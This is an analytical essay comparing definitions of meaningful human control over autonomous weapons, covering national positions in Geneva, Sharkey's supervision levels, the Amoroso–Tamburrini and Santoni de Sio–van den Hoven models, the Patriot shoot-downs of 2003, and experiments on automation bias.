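Israel's position comes closest to that of the United States. Its delegates in Geneva have spoken of human judgement throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to the decision to use it. This resembles UNIDIR's process view, but it makes the requirement easy to meet, because the engineers who wrote a target profile also exercised judgement. The formula does not specify how much of the judgement must come from someone who knows the circumstances of a particular attack.

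Russia accepts that human control is an important limit on autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It has dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political notion with no basis in law. The methods of control it lists include reliable technology, limits on targets, area and time, and the ability of an operator or a higher-level control system to deactivate the weapon. These overlap considerably with the ICRC's measures. The main difference is that the ICRC would make them mandatory, while Russia would let governments choose which to use.

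India and Türkiye have put less emphasis on formulas of their own. India has warned that autonomous weapons could widen the technological gap between states and make war more tempting by reducing an attacker's casualties, but it considers a binding treaty premature. Türkiye supports human control in general terms and has resisted a ban on weapons that states have not yet defined.

Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" combines a prohibition with a flexible test. People may supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. The second option could describe a carefully restricted mission over open water, but Article 36's objection to the British pledge of 2013, that somebody always sets some limits, also applies to it.

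China has accepted the idea of a prohibition but defines the forbidden weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself so that its abilities grow beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover hardly any real weapons. A munition that hunted people by itself would fall outside the ban if it could be stopped or if its software never changed after launch.

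China's definition therefore sets an extremely low minimum. The American directive names no forbidden weapon, but its review could stop weapons that China's definition would allow.

### Whether "appropriate" sets a minimum

Critics argue that a department that wants a weapon can always call its own level of judgement appropriate. The Arms Control Association complained in 2023 that the new directive, like the old one, did not clarify the phrase. Human Rights Watch accepted that the wording recognised the value of human judgement but considered the reissue a missed opportunity to explain the phrase. It also noted that the directive allows exports of these weapons, which end exclusive US control over them. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic added that the policy binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, the police or border guards.

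The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", so the strictness of the limit depends on what they intend. The limit is strict if the commander intends a ten-minute search of a firing range, but a weapon meant to search a province for a week can comply by staying in the province for that week. This provision would not stop such a mission, though others, on civilians and the law of war, might.

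Defenders of the formula can reply that the law of war sets minimum requirements, which the procedure makes more specific. A weapon's developers must twice convince officials from different parts of the department and support their claims with tests. A treaty that merely replaced "appropriate" with "meaningful" would be less specific. Even Article 36 was willing to accept the word "appropriate".

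This defends the adjective well, but it doesn't address the case for outright limits. The campaigners and the ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, no matter how thoroughly officials had reviewed them. Under the directive, the same officials weigh the military benefits and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, usually without publishing their reasons.

The defence also depends on the department following its own procedures, and a recent audit gives some reason for doubt. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI,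 and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. As of February, only three of the ten posts in the division that helps teach the guidelines were filled.

The survey was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the ten included surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons, so it doesn't show that any autonomous weapon passed a senior review improperly. But the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy, and weapons that undergo senior review to be monitored, so the gaps concern safeguards that the American reply relies on.

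The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to set minimum requirements for "appropriate human judgement". Its draft defence bill for 2027, completed in June 2026, would require the department to ensure that personnel actually exercise such judgement, whereas the directive's central sentence requires systems to be designed so that they can. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require systems to permit human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. It would also require them to give operators adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic used to select targets.

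If Congress enacted these conditions, a munition that nobody could supervise after launch would probably fail them, although the 2023 directive might allow it. The draft does not specify how much time a supervisor needs to decide, or how many weapons one person may supervise. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against an adapting enemy, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

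## How much human involvement each definition requires

The American directive calls for "appropriate levels" of judgement but does not list any levels. Noel Sharkey, then chair of the scholars' association ICRAC, lists five in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a paper he wrote for the Geneva experts. He adapted them from research on how people supervise machinery. The scale describes what a person does before a weapon strikes, so it can be used to compare definitions that are worded very differently.

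### Five levels of supervision

Sharkey had already presented the levels at an expert meeting in March 2014. His verdicts then, recorded in the ICRC's report of the meeting, were less strict than those he gave four years later.

| Level | Who does what | Verdict in 2014 | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Ideal |
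| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Could be acceptable with enough time | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

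Sharkey draws his reasons from psychology. People reason automatically when they ride a bicycle and deliberately when they make a diplomatic decision. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, and stress or haste easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning is quick, but people who rely on it settle ambiguous cases at once, invent intentions, accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. In his examples, an observer sees people loading rakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles, or sees a man firing a gun and misses the wolf that is hunting his goats.

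At level 1, the person meets five conditions that Sharkey considers necessary for meaningful human control: they know the target area at the time of the attack, notice changes since the planning, take an active part, have time to weigh the target's importance and the likely civilian harm, and can stop the attack quickly. A pilot who picks a target by hand in two seconds would not meet these conditions. At level 2, the quality of control depends largely on time and distraction, and a person given a ranked list may also be tempted to accept the first entry.

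Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He cites an experiment in which operators who only approved a computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), American defence officials often reassure worried audiences by promising a human in the loop. Sharkey would not accept that promise even if it were department policy, because a person at level 3 is also in the loop.

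At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. Sharkey argues that this undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians, and that a short veto period leaves no time for doubt. Level 5 describes autonomous weapons, and he rejects it outright.

The scale is hard to reconcile with ICRAC's position on defensive guns. A ship's gun that fires at missiles by itself while the crew watches is at level 4 at best, but the *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) said that such systems "may be acceptable when used defensively against military objects". It named the American Phalanx and C-RAM and the German Mantis. These weapons repeat a small set of programmed actions in predictable, uncluttered surroundings, and people monitor them constantly and can shut them down. ICRAC urged caution about giving them a larger role.

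The same statement includes time to deliberate on the nature of the target in its minimum conditions for meaningful control. A crew does not have that time when a missile is seconds away, so ICRAC's exception depends on the kind of target and the surroundings. Sharkey's scale includes neither factor.

### Three human roles

The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini built these missing factors into a model. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC, they argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon and use.

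The Dutch government held that commanders can exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, which resembles the process view. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too permissive as a uniform standard. They accept it for targets that planners know about and can map, but not for targets that turn up during an operation. They also consider a uniform requirement that humans select targets too strict, because it would forbid using Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome to intercept missiles, a use whose lawfulness governments had not seriously disputed.

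In their 2021 article, Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the purpose of human control rather than from a level of control. They give the person three roles: fail-safe, bearer of accountability and moral agent.

As a fail-safe, the person prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. In tests, deliberately misleading inputs have made image-recognition software mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that people would easily avoid. So even if a machine made no more mistakes than soldiers on average, it would make different ones, and a person could catch some of them.

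At the ICRC's 2014 meeting, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could avoid some human weaknesses because they need not protect themselves when a target is uncertain, or feel anger or fear. People under stress also fit new information into what they already believe, which Arkin linked to the 1988 incident in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. He thought machines might eventually obey the law better than soldiers in narrow situations, though "not soon and not easily". If he is right, the case for a human fail-safe could weaken in those situations, but it would still hold wherever a person can recognise errors that the machine misses.

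The second role, accountability, depends on what a commander can foresee. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander sends a munition against a radar on an empty hillside. The commander controls the radar's destruction if the munition would destroy it in every relevantly similar situation and nothing else would. The commander must also be confident that the real hillside resembles the one they have in mind. That confidence is harder to justify in a crowded town, or when enemy machines are interacting with the weapon.

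If a bizarre recognition error leads to an unlawful strike, the commander, the engineers and the weapon reviewers can all plausibly say they could not have expected the error. Criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, so a court might find nobody guilty of what would otherwise be a war crime.

The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander would use the weapon only where conditions guarantee permissible results, and that a commander who used it elsewhere would be responsible for doing so. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that commanders often can't know whether those conditions hold. They also argue that state compensation for the damage would not be enough, because it does not replace the punishment of individuals.

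The third role requires a moral agent to make decisions about people's lives, bodies and property, including those of combatants. Amoroso and Tamburrini follow the philosopher Robert Sparrow in arguing that when a machine launches an attack by itself, nobody decides whether the target should live or die. Burri compares the machine to a hunting lion, which shows its prey no disrespect. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that checking whether a target is lawful is different from valuing a life.

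The model is strict largely because of this last role. Better testing could reduce the need for a fail-safe, and new legal duties might make it easier to hold commanders responsible, but no technical improvement would turn the machine into a moral agent. If the weapon is reliable and someone is accountable for its use, readers who agree with Burri have less reason to insist that a person choose each target.

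### A high default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini require level 1 or 2 for every weapon unless states have agreed on an exception. They treat level 5 as incompatible with meaningful human control, except where limits on area and time are so strict that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. Their level 4 differs from Sharkey's only in that they describe a supervisor who keeps the power to override the software and leave out his mention of restricted time.

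States would write the exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers three sets of facts:

- What the weapon is for: defence or attack, a target chosen in advance or found during the operation, and people or inhabited objects as opposed to uninhabited ones.
- Where it operates, above all whether civilians, civilian objects, friendly forces or enemy autonomous systems are present.
- How it works, including whether it loiters, learns or coordinates with others in a swarm.

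The "then" part sets the level of human involvement. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in sufficiently structured surroundings, then it requires level 4, in which a person supervises its choice of targets and can override it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also suggest two exceptions at level 3. One covers targets that people selected during planning, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing affecting the strike's lawfulness has changed. The other covers people and crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas, so that an operator can check whether anyone has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. They mention Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone that can reportedly operate fully autonomously. Under their rule, a person would have to approve its targets.

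If a commander sends a munition directly to a mapped enemy fuel depot that staff validated the day before, the target is known in advance, so level 3 is enough. An operator looks at current images, confirms that no civilians have moved in, and approves the strike. If the commander instead sends the munition to search for fuel lorries on a busy road, no exception applies and a person must choose each lorry, because the targets are new, people are driving them, civilian traffic surrounds them, and the munition loiters.

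The model is less clear if the munition searches for enemy lorries in an empty desert. The absence of civilians allows level 3, but loitering favours level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini call loitering a "compelling factor" for these higher levels in *Filling the Empty Box*, while they write in their 2021 article that it should "in principle" favour them. Neither wording settles whether loitering outweighs the absence of civilians, so negotiators would have to decide.

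The wording of an order can also change the level. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. If the order is to destroy a specific line of tanks that an operator has already identified, Amoroso and Tamburrini classify the attack as level 1 because the human choice covers all the tanks, even though each missile picking its own tank looks like level 5. They see a missing link between the person's decision and the strike if the order is to destroy whatever tanks the missiles find in a designated box on the map.

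Amoroso and Tamburrini differ from the ICRC mainly on how to treat a weapon that no rule mentions. The ICRC would permit it within general limits if neither of its prohibitions applied, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to select its targets until states agreed otherwise. They want to stop governments from granting themselves exceptions, and would have each state notify the others of any exception it seeks and give ethical and legal reasons for it.

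That protection makes the model harder to negotiate. A country that already uses defensive guns would probably refuse to join until it got an exception for them. Because the CCW decides by consensus, another country could block that exception, and the first could then block the whole treaty. The model is therefore easier to negotiate if the treaty itself lists the exceptions for existing defensive weapons.

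Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a high level of human involvement would not be enough by itself. They also want designers to give operators information they can understand and the reasons for a machine's suggestion, and armies to train people to question it. They acknowledge that deep neural networks make such explanations difficult because the way they learn patterns is opaque to users.

### Four weapons

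Four cases illustrate these differences. The first is Phalanx, a ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, then assess whether it has destroyed them. On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one against a Houthi missile over the Red Sea. The missile came within a nautical mile of the ship (Navy Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in about six seconds. The gun can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*).

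The second case is a loitering munition that targets radar emitters, such as Israel's Harpy NG. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that it can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars without human action after activation. They describe its ability to distinguish objects as limited.

The third is a drone whose operator picks a vehicle and whose software steers it for the last stretch. The fourth is a drone sent to find and strike vehicles in an area. The British Brimstone missile closely resembles both, although it doesn't loiter. In one mode it searches a designated area for targets by itself. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

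The definitions seldom name particular weapons, so most of the entries below are inferences from their general terms. "Differentiated model" means Amoroso and Tamburrini's.

| | Defence gun against missiles | Munition hunting radars | Drone steering to a chosen vehicle | Drone hunting vehicles in an area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Acceptable if a barrage counts as one attack and the crew can stop it | A human judgement close to the strike, or a short search of a small, well-understood area | Acceptable if the operator understands the target and its surroundings | A new judgement for each vehicle, or for each group observed together |
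| Process view | Sound decisions on when and where to switch it on | Recent intelligence about the radars and what is near them | Validation by staff or, if time is short, by the operator | Planning that covers every vehicle the drone may strike, or further decisions during the mission |
| ICRC | Permitted with supervision and no civilians present | Military radars only, no civilians present, limited area and time, supervision where feasible | Outside its proposed rules on autonomous weapons; existing law applies | Only vehicles that are military by nature, with the same restrictions and a limited number of strikes |
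| United States | Usually exempt from senior review | Senior review, but no approval of each radar | Semi-autonomous, so exempt from senior review | Senior review, but no approval of each vehicle |
| Differentiated model | Level 4, if states agree on the exception | Level 1 or 2; level 3 for a radar known in advance | Level 1 | Level 1 or 2; possibly level 3 where no civilians are present |

Every definition can accommodate the defence gun, for somewhat different reasons. Article 36 can do so only by treating the barrage as one attack. The process view gives weight to the captain's decision to activate the gun and the staff's knowledge of the airspace. The ICRC relies on the nature of the target and the empty surroundings, and the United States on the operator's ability to intervene and the gun's role in defending a crewed ship. Amoroso and Tamburrini can accept the gun because a missile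 has no crew, so destroying it does not require the moral decision that taking a life does.

But the agreement is about one use of the gun, not the gun itself. The U.S. Navy says the current version can also engage small fast boats, aircraft and helicopters. These may have people aboard, and a fast boat could belong to smugglers or fishermen.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 report would allow level 4 for weapons that defend ships and other inhabited places, which could cover firing at a crewed boat. Their 2021 article confines level 4 to purely defensive weapons that target objects, and requires at least level 3 for inhabited targets. The later rule fits their concern with moral agency better. The ICRC would exclude civilian-type boats as targets because they are not military objectives by nature. The American exemption could still apply if the boat counts as an object and the gun does not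 select its crew as targets.

**The radar hunter.** How each definition applies depends heavily on how the army uses the munition. Suppose staff have located one enemy radar on an uninhabited island, and an operator launches the munition at it from ten minutes' flight away. The American directive would treat this use as semi-autonomous. Article 36 could accept the judgement as recent enough if the operator understood the island well. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the operator confirm the target at level 3.

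If the munition searches a coastal district for nine hours and may attack any radar of a certain model, the enemy could move a mobile radar from a field to hospital grounds after the launch. Article 36 would probably require an opportunity to intervene, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the radar. The ICRC accepts military radars as targets, but the commander could hardly keep civilians out of an inhabited district for nine hours. The American directive would require a senior review of the design, but nobody would have to approve the specific radar. Supporters of the process view would need to explain how a judgement made before launch still covers a target found hours later.

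**The drone with a chosen target.** This is the other case that all the definitions can readily accept, since a person has picked the particular vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign level 1 to munitions that lock on to a target an operator has chosen, even though software guides them afterwards.

But the classification assumes that the software keeps tracking the right vehicle. If a drone flies its last 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour, the operator has no part in the decision for 18 seconds. In that time, the software could lose the target behind a passing bus or confuse it with a similar lorry at a junction. Sharkey's conditions for level 1 include a means of stopping the attack quickly, so a drone that loses its radio link at the start of those 18 seconds would fail them. A longer final stretch makes the problem worse. If the software is allowed to choose another target after losing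 the vehicle, the weapon belongs in the fourth case.

Suppose a commander sends a drone with four small missiles to search 30 square kilometres of farmland for two hours and strike armoured vehicles. Article 36 would require four human judgements, one for each missile, unless a group of vehicles could count as one attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require a person to choose the targets, because the drone attacks crewed vehicles, operates among civilians and loiters.

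The ICRC would not require a person to select each vehicle, but it would forbid this mission because civilians live and work in the area. If the commander moved the same search to an evacuated desert and met the ICRC's other conditions, the drone could strike tanks without a person approving each strike. The American directive permits both missions in principle, subject to senior review.

Supporters of the process view can reach either result. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argued that human control over autonomous weapons is most effective across the whole targeting process, and that any evaluation should consider the mission and the surroundings. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, objects that the usual idea of full autonomy is detached from military planning. Neither argument shows that anyone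 considered the particular vehicle the drone destroys.

The disagreement is over whether a person must know about each individual target or need only choose the category of target, the place and the time. The ICRC is closer to the United States than to Article 36 on this point, because the ICRC and the United States would both let a person authorise targets without identifying each one, though the ICRC would allow this only within compulsory limits.

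The history of the Brimstone missile gives some support to those who demand that a human choose the targets. The Royal Air Force had a missile that could select targets within a designated area, but it still needed one that let a person select them. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that even users of such weapons question whether offensive autonomy is acceptable. But this evidence concerns only the rules for one campaign, in Afghanistan. An air force could reject autonomous target selection in Afghan villages and still accept it against a tank column in an empty desert.

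### Whether the levels form a ranking

Amoroso and Tamburrini order the five levels by decreasing human control. Approving a target seems to involve more control than being able to veto it, but a person who has to approve many targets has less time for each.

An article in War on the Rocks discusses CODE, an American programme to let one person supervise a group of unmanned aircraft. Suppose ten aircraft in such a group each propose a target every five minutes. A supervisor who must approve every target has 30 seconds for each. If the group doubles in size, the supervisor has only 15 seconds, but the system is still at level 3.

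This can change the ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Software finds 360 vehicles in an hour, 18 of them civilian. An operator who looks at each vehicle for 10 seconds recognises 20% of the civilian ones, and one who looks for 60 seconds recognises 80%. Neither operator ever rejects a military vehicle by mistake.

If the operator has to approve all 360 vehicles, they have 10 seconds for each. The operator fails to recognize 80% of the 18 civilian vehicles as civilian, so the expected number of civilian vehicles struck is 14.4.

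The army could instead let the software attack 300 vehicles that look clearly military and refer the other 60 to the operator. Suppose 3 of the 300 and 15 of the 60 are civilian. The software strikes all 3. The operator now has 60 seconds for each doubtful vehicle and misses 20% of the 15, or another 3, so the expected total is 6 civilian vehicles struck.

The army could also slow down and show the operator only 60 vehicles from the original mix during the hour, requiring approval for each. About 3 would be civilian, and the operator would miss 0.6 of them on average.

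| Arrangement | Time per decision | Civilian vehicles struck | Military vehicles struck | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves all 360 | 10 seconds | 14.4 | 342 | 4.0% |
| Software attacks 300; person approves from the other 60 | 60 seconds | 6 | 342 | 1.7% |
| Software proposes only 60; person approves each | 60 seconds | 0.6 | 57 | 1.0% |

The second arrangement uses level 5 for most vehicles, yet it harms fewer civilians than requiring an operator to approve every attack with 10 seconds for each decision. The operator is a better fail-safe with fewer decisions to make. But nobody chooses the 300 vehicles that the software attacks, so the arrangement fails the requirement of moral agency, and it is harder to assign accountability for the 3 mistakes among them.

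Universal approval serves those two roles little better if the operator has no time to think. According to a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, leaving the decision to a controlling human could make that person formally responsible without giving them real control. The operator would be formally responsible for all 14 or so wrongful strikes after thinking about each for ten seconds.

The levels can therefore rank two arrangements only if the time, information and workload are similar. Level 3 with ten minutes may give a person more control than level 2 with ten seconds. Sharkey partly avoids this problem by building deliberation into level 1, and his 2014 verdict on level 3 also depended on time. His later verdict implies that extra time can't make approval acceptable. The Tomahawk experiment supports his concern about automation bias, but it tested only one interface, so it can't establish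 that the concern applies to every weapon and workload.

The third arrangement is the safest of the three in this example, but it strikes far fewer military vehicles. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept this reduction. They argue that human control should limit the pace of attacks to what people can think through, except for certain defensive weapons. Their exception for Phalanx is further justified because the enemy decides when the missiles arrive, so the ship's crew can't take more time. An army that sends a drone to look for vehicles, however, can usually have it propose fewer targets.

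## Whether a human who approves a strike is in control

An operator with more time for each target can think harder about it, but may still approve the wrong one if they can't see the software's mistakes. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed that a strike is under human control if it responds to human reasons and someone understands the system well enough to answer for it. Their test doesn't depend on whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.

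### Tracking and tracing

The test adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their view, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that they ought to help a neighbour in danger but be unable to leave the house, so their behaviour doesn't respond to the reason. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its operators as one such process, through which people act at a distance.

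The tracking condition requires this whole process to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. It draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and depends on what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander wants to strike a building because only soldiers are inside. The process tracks that reason if it would detect children when they were there, not report them when they weren't, and hold back the strike if it found any. A correct strike isn't sufficient evidence of tracking, because the system may have been right by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so the software would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

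The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They do not have to be present at the strike. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but their responsibility goes back to the decision to drink before driving.

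A person can approve a strike when neither the tracking nor the tracing condition holds. For example, software trained to recognise armed pickup trucks from photographs in which most of the trucks had roof racks might also mark family cars with roof racks. An officer who sees a red box around a blurred vehicle and has ten seconds to decide would approve a strike on a family car as readily as on an armed truck, so the process does not track the reason for the strike. Tracing also fails if the officer accepts responsibility but has never heard about the roof racks, while the programmers know about them but assume that officers will catch the mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a similar split between programmers and commanders a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines such a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

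Both conditions might hold even if no human approves each shot. A ship's gun could fire automatically at small, fast objects over water that the navy has closed to all traffic. The ship's captain has studied the test results, switches the gun off whenever friendly aircraft are due, and accepts responsibility for whatever it hits. The gun can't recognise civilians, but the closure keeps them out of range. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this kind of solution, and compare it to giving self-driving cars their own lanes so that the cars never meet a cyclist.

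Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person close to the strike, but they doubt that following NATO's existing procedures would be enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the supervision it needs, how quickly staff could switch it off, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A rule that makes commanders responsible does not give them this knowledge. They also think that robots of the time could not track the relevant reasons if the robots started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings.

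The test is permissive in other ways. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), some people would say that an engineer who codes part of a weapon's targeting exercises some human control, even if the weapon later selects targets on its own. That engineer could satisfy the tracing condition if they also understood the weapon's effects and their own responsibility for them. The human reasons do not have to be good ones either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants and she is clearly culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result, so other rules have to determine whether the attack is permissible. They also do not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, so their test lacks a threshold, as the campaigners' definition does.

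### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign. In another incident, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked and destroyed the battery. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) reconstructed the events from official inquiries and the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory.

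Patriot's software sorts objects in the air into categories such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system can fire by itself once the crew has set it to "ready", and operators have only a few seconds to veto. Bode and Watts report that US forces used automatic mode in the war. But the British inquiry found that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, and according to Scharre, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

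The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the particular threat from Iraq, so a friendly jet could match them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

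The battery was there to destroy enemy missiles, but the decision to fire did not track that reason. It responded to a flight profile that a friendly aircraft could share, and the battery's crew had no better information to correct it. Tracing is harder to assess. The army already knew that the classification was unreliable, and the identification system had performed poorly in exercises. Instead of explaining these weaknesses to crews, the army repeatedly said that a technical fix was coming, so the people deciding whether to fire did not understand the faults. An official who knew about the faults and accepted responsibility for fielding the system anyway could satisfy the tracing condition, but this would not have protected the Tornado's crew.

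The army had also reduced its operators' training and experience because it was confident in automatic mode. That confidence rested partly on the 1991 Gulf War, when official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the share at less than 9%. Hawley and his colleagues argued that automatic operation demands more human expertise, because the operator has to recognise the unusual case in which the software is wrong.

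### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Bode and Watts see Patriot as part of a wider pattern in which operators moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more of the work. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems, and studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. The operators' remaining tasks were "minimal but impossibly complex", because they had little to do until something went wrong and then had seconds to understand it.

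On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just attacked bases housing American troops and expected retaliation. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. They tried to get authorisation to fire but could not reach their superiors, and they had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

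It is unclear whether the system was in automatic mode. The official explanation is that the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think this suggests manual operation, because the two fly so differently that the software should not have confused them. If they are right, a person identified the target and fired, but the strike still failed the tracking condition.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become meaningless in some targeting decisions. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and in their view this use has created an unspoken norm that a very small human role is appropriate. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's choice instead of just trusting it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists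 the corresponding ways a controller can fail: ignorance of the system, lack of situational awareness, and automation bias.

The study shows that people can be present and nominally in charge while having little influence on a strike. It can't show how often this happens, because Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, and their catalogue records technical features without measuring how crews perform. The C-RAM guns had no reported collateral damage in eleven years, which suggests that a supervised system can have a good record, although the empty sky around a base may explain more of that record than the supervision does.

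The article in War on the Rocks discusses similar weapons but argues that human involvement can make results worse and may also create an illusion of control that distracts people from better safeguards. Bode and Watts also reject illusory control, but they would limit the weapons so that operators can exercise real control.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Researchers have tried to measure in experiments how readily people accept bad advice from software, because accident investigations can't measure it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 test of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

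Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

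Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI system, the chance of a change was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong.

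These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes had no consequences.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. To measure automation bias more directly, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%.

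Those percentages understate the problem because they include many rounds with correct advice. When Kahn and colleagues considered only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets made these errors even though they were under no threat.

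Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. Before receiving any advice, they correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft. The civilians managed 52%, which is barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The statistical adjustment includes practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill, and the two surveys were three years apart.

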